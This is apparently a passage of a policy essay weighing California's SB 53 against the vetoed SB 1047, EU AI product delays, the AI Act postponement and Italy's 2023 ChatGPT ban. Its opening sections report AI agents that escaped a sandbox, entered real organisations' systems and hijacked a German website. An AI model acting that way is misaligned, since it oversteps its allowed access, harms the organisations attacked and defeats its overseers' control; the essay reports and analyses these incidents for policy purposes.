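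Those disclosures did some of what supporters hope mandatory reports will do. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that OpenAI's announcement had prompted her company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. The company found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce.

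Voluntary disclosure has gaps too. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack but limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregular behaviour weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to judge how well the company had responded.

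A lower threshold would fix most of this. OpenAI itself proposed covering any conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The gap is poor evidence against regulation, because the law is narrow partly due to opponents of regulation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

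### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed bill, took the intrusion as proof that they had been right. Wiener told Mission Local that critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong, and that the bill would have covered the incident. In July, soon after the intrusion, he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

Autonomous hacking became a danger sooner than many critics expected, and by the summer of 2026 it was no longer hypothetical. But SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous damage. These have not happened, so the people who doubted those risks have not yet been proved wrong.

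The claim that SB 1047 would have covered the incident is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the incident increased this risk, but that would have been harder than disputing that someone was hurt.

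It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits could have led companies to take more precautions. An auditor might have noticed that a sandbox was connected to the outside. But OpenAI's own security staff had missed the flaw that the models used, and a yearly audit of procedures would probably have missed it too.

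A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. That is about right for audits, which the bill would have required from 2026 and Illinois will require from 2028. Safety plans would have come only about a year earlier, since SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna, who had also opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants the federal government to regulate AI instead, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive law.

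### What California has yet to build

It is still hard to tell whether developers are obeying SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened a secure portal for incident reports, and large developers must normally submit summaries of internal risks every three months, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. When she later asked whether any reports had come in, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Cal OES's first public report on incidents is not due until 2027, as LAist noted, and companies may be able to keep trade secrets out of it.

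In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and a dozen co-authors describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government is meant to check what they say, but that checking is largely missing. California still has to decide how detailed a safety framework must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. It also needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and more of the serious incidents need to be reported. The paper adds that AI capable of fully automating AI research, which the law's drafters barely addressed, could improve too fast for yearly reviews of a safety plan to keep up.

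These are signs of a rule with a low D, and officials can raise D. California took one step in September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system of state-recognised, independent AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Recognising auditors does not itself require frontier developers to hire them, but a later requirement would be of little use without recognised auditors.

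### Products that reached Europe late

Lofgren's fear that companies would withhold their models has come true in Europe, though mostly because of other laws. By January 2025, European rules had delayed Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta's AI assistant, Apple's AI features and OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to Fortune (2025). This list leaves out products that arrived on time, so it can't show how common delays are.

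*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a full count by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK, compared with the United States.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that companies delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
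| Meta's releases | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the world's top-ranked model | 71 days, for one version | None |

The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each delay. They attributed 56 of the 68 delays to regulation and 9 to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Companies have a motive to blame regulators when a product is not ready, so 56 may be somewhat too high.

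Data protection law, chiefly the GDPR, was the main regulatory cause of delays, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. For example, Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta launched it in the UK that October and in the EU the following March. The UK had kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain the later EU launch. GovAI's researchers attribute it to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to AI.

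GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delay. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Delays had also become less common, and in the first five months of 2026 companies released every public model in Europe and the United States at the same time. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now be the greater obstacle, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and restricted access to its Mythos model.

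John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asked European policymakers to consider the risk of such delays when they write AI rules, according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. That is a reasonable jeopardy argument, but a delay has to be weighed against what the rule protected. A European who waited 71 days to use a chatbot through its website lost something, though probably not much, since business customers could use the same model through its programming interface from the first day.

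In June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year with the new operating systems. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames another law, the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' services work with their own. Apple said regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting other companies' assistants safely. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that Apple had held back AI features in Europe once before, and that this time it gave no date for their arrival.

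The details partly support Apple's explanation. Siri AI was still due to reach Europeans on Mac computers and Apple's headset, whose operating systems the Digital Markets Act does not cover. If the software had simply been unfinished, Apple would have had no reason to limit the European release to those devices. But Apple could also have complied by giving rivals the access that the regulators wanted, and it has a commercial interest in refusing. Either way, the case concerns competition between assistants and provides very little evidence about rules against catastrophic risks.

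### The AI Act's postponement

The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules before anyone could see their effects. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

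European companies had lobbied for a postponement. It is better evidence that the law was impractical on its original schedule than that the law was harmful, though some critics see it as an admission of harm. Requirements that have never applied to a company can't have ruined it, although it may have spent money preparing for them, and uncertainty about the dates may have put off some investors. The postponement also means the Center for Data Innovation's five-year cost forecast will remain untested until the 2030s.

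The act's supporters also made a bold forecast. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for it, called it a launchpad for European startups to lead the global AI race. Three years later, the strongest models are American and Chinese. Breton's prediction has been no more accurate than OpenAI's, though most of the act has not applied for long enough to have the effect he predicted.

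### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The only clean test of a sudden ban on a popular AI product was in Italy. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting Italians' personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on April 28.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to measure the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

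They also looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched it before the ban. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly in Italy relative to this mix. That probably helps explain why output recovered so soon, although some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

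Output fell by half for only two days, which amounts to one day's work, or about 0.4% of a working year. Even that estimate may be too high. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found a more mixed result in daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code just after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% figure therefore depends on which programmers are in the sample and how their work is measured.

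The ban was at least partly futile as a way to keep Italians off ChatGPT, since many could get round it within days. But the authority wanted to change OpenAI's conduct, and a ban that users can evade may still put pressure on a company that wants to operate legally. The authority had some success. Before returning, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

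### How much a mild law can reveal

The American record covers less than a year of a law that requires little of companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have considered much stricter bills but passed only the moderate ones. OpenAI's 2024 forecast was about a bill that required yearly audits and a shutdown capability, and SB 53 requires neither.

The absence of an exodus under SB 53 may be only weak evidence about SB 1047, as an invented example shows. Suppose we initially give OpenAI a 50% chance of being right about SB 1047, the stricter bill. Suppose also that the milder SB 53 had a 10% chance of driving companies away if OpenAI was right, and a 1% chance if it was wrong. Seeing no company leave then lowers the chance that OpenAI was right only from 50% to about 48%.

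The record counts more strongly against opponents who predicted much the same about SB 53 itself. If even a duty to publish a safety plan were enough to ruin California's industry, some sign of it should have appeared by now, despite the boom. Claims of a small or slow effect are harder to dismiss, because the boom could easily hide one.

The boom does not prove supporters right, either. Newsom predicted that the industry would thrive under SB 53, and it has, but it was already thriving before he signed the law, and it also thrived in places without such a law. The more important prediction is that transparency will make AI safer. So far, the best-known disclosures of dangerous incidents have come from companies that the law did not require to report them.

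Better evidence is coming. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, California's first incident report is due in 2027, and Illinois's first compulsory audits will follow in 2028. Opponents and supporters of the laws could make this evidence more useful by recording now how many incidents they expect in California's report, how many faults they expect the Illinois auditors to find, and how many developers they expect to have left either state by 2028.
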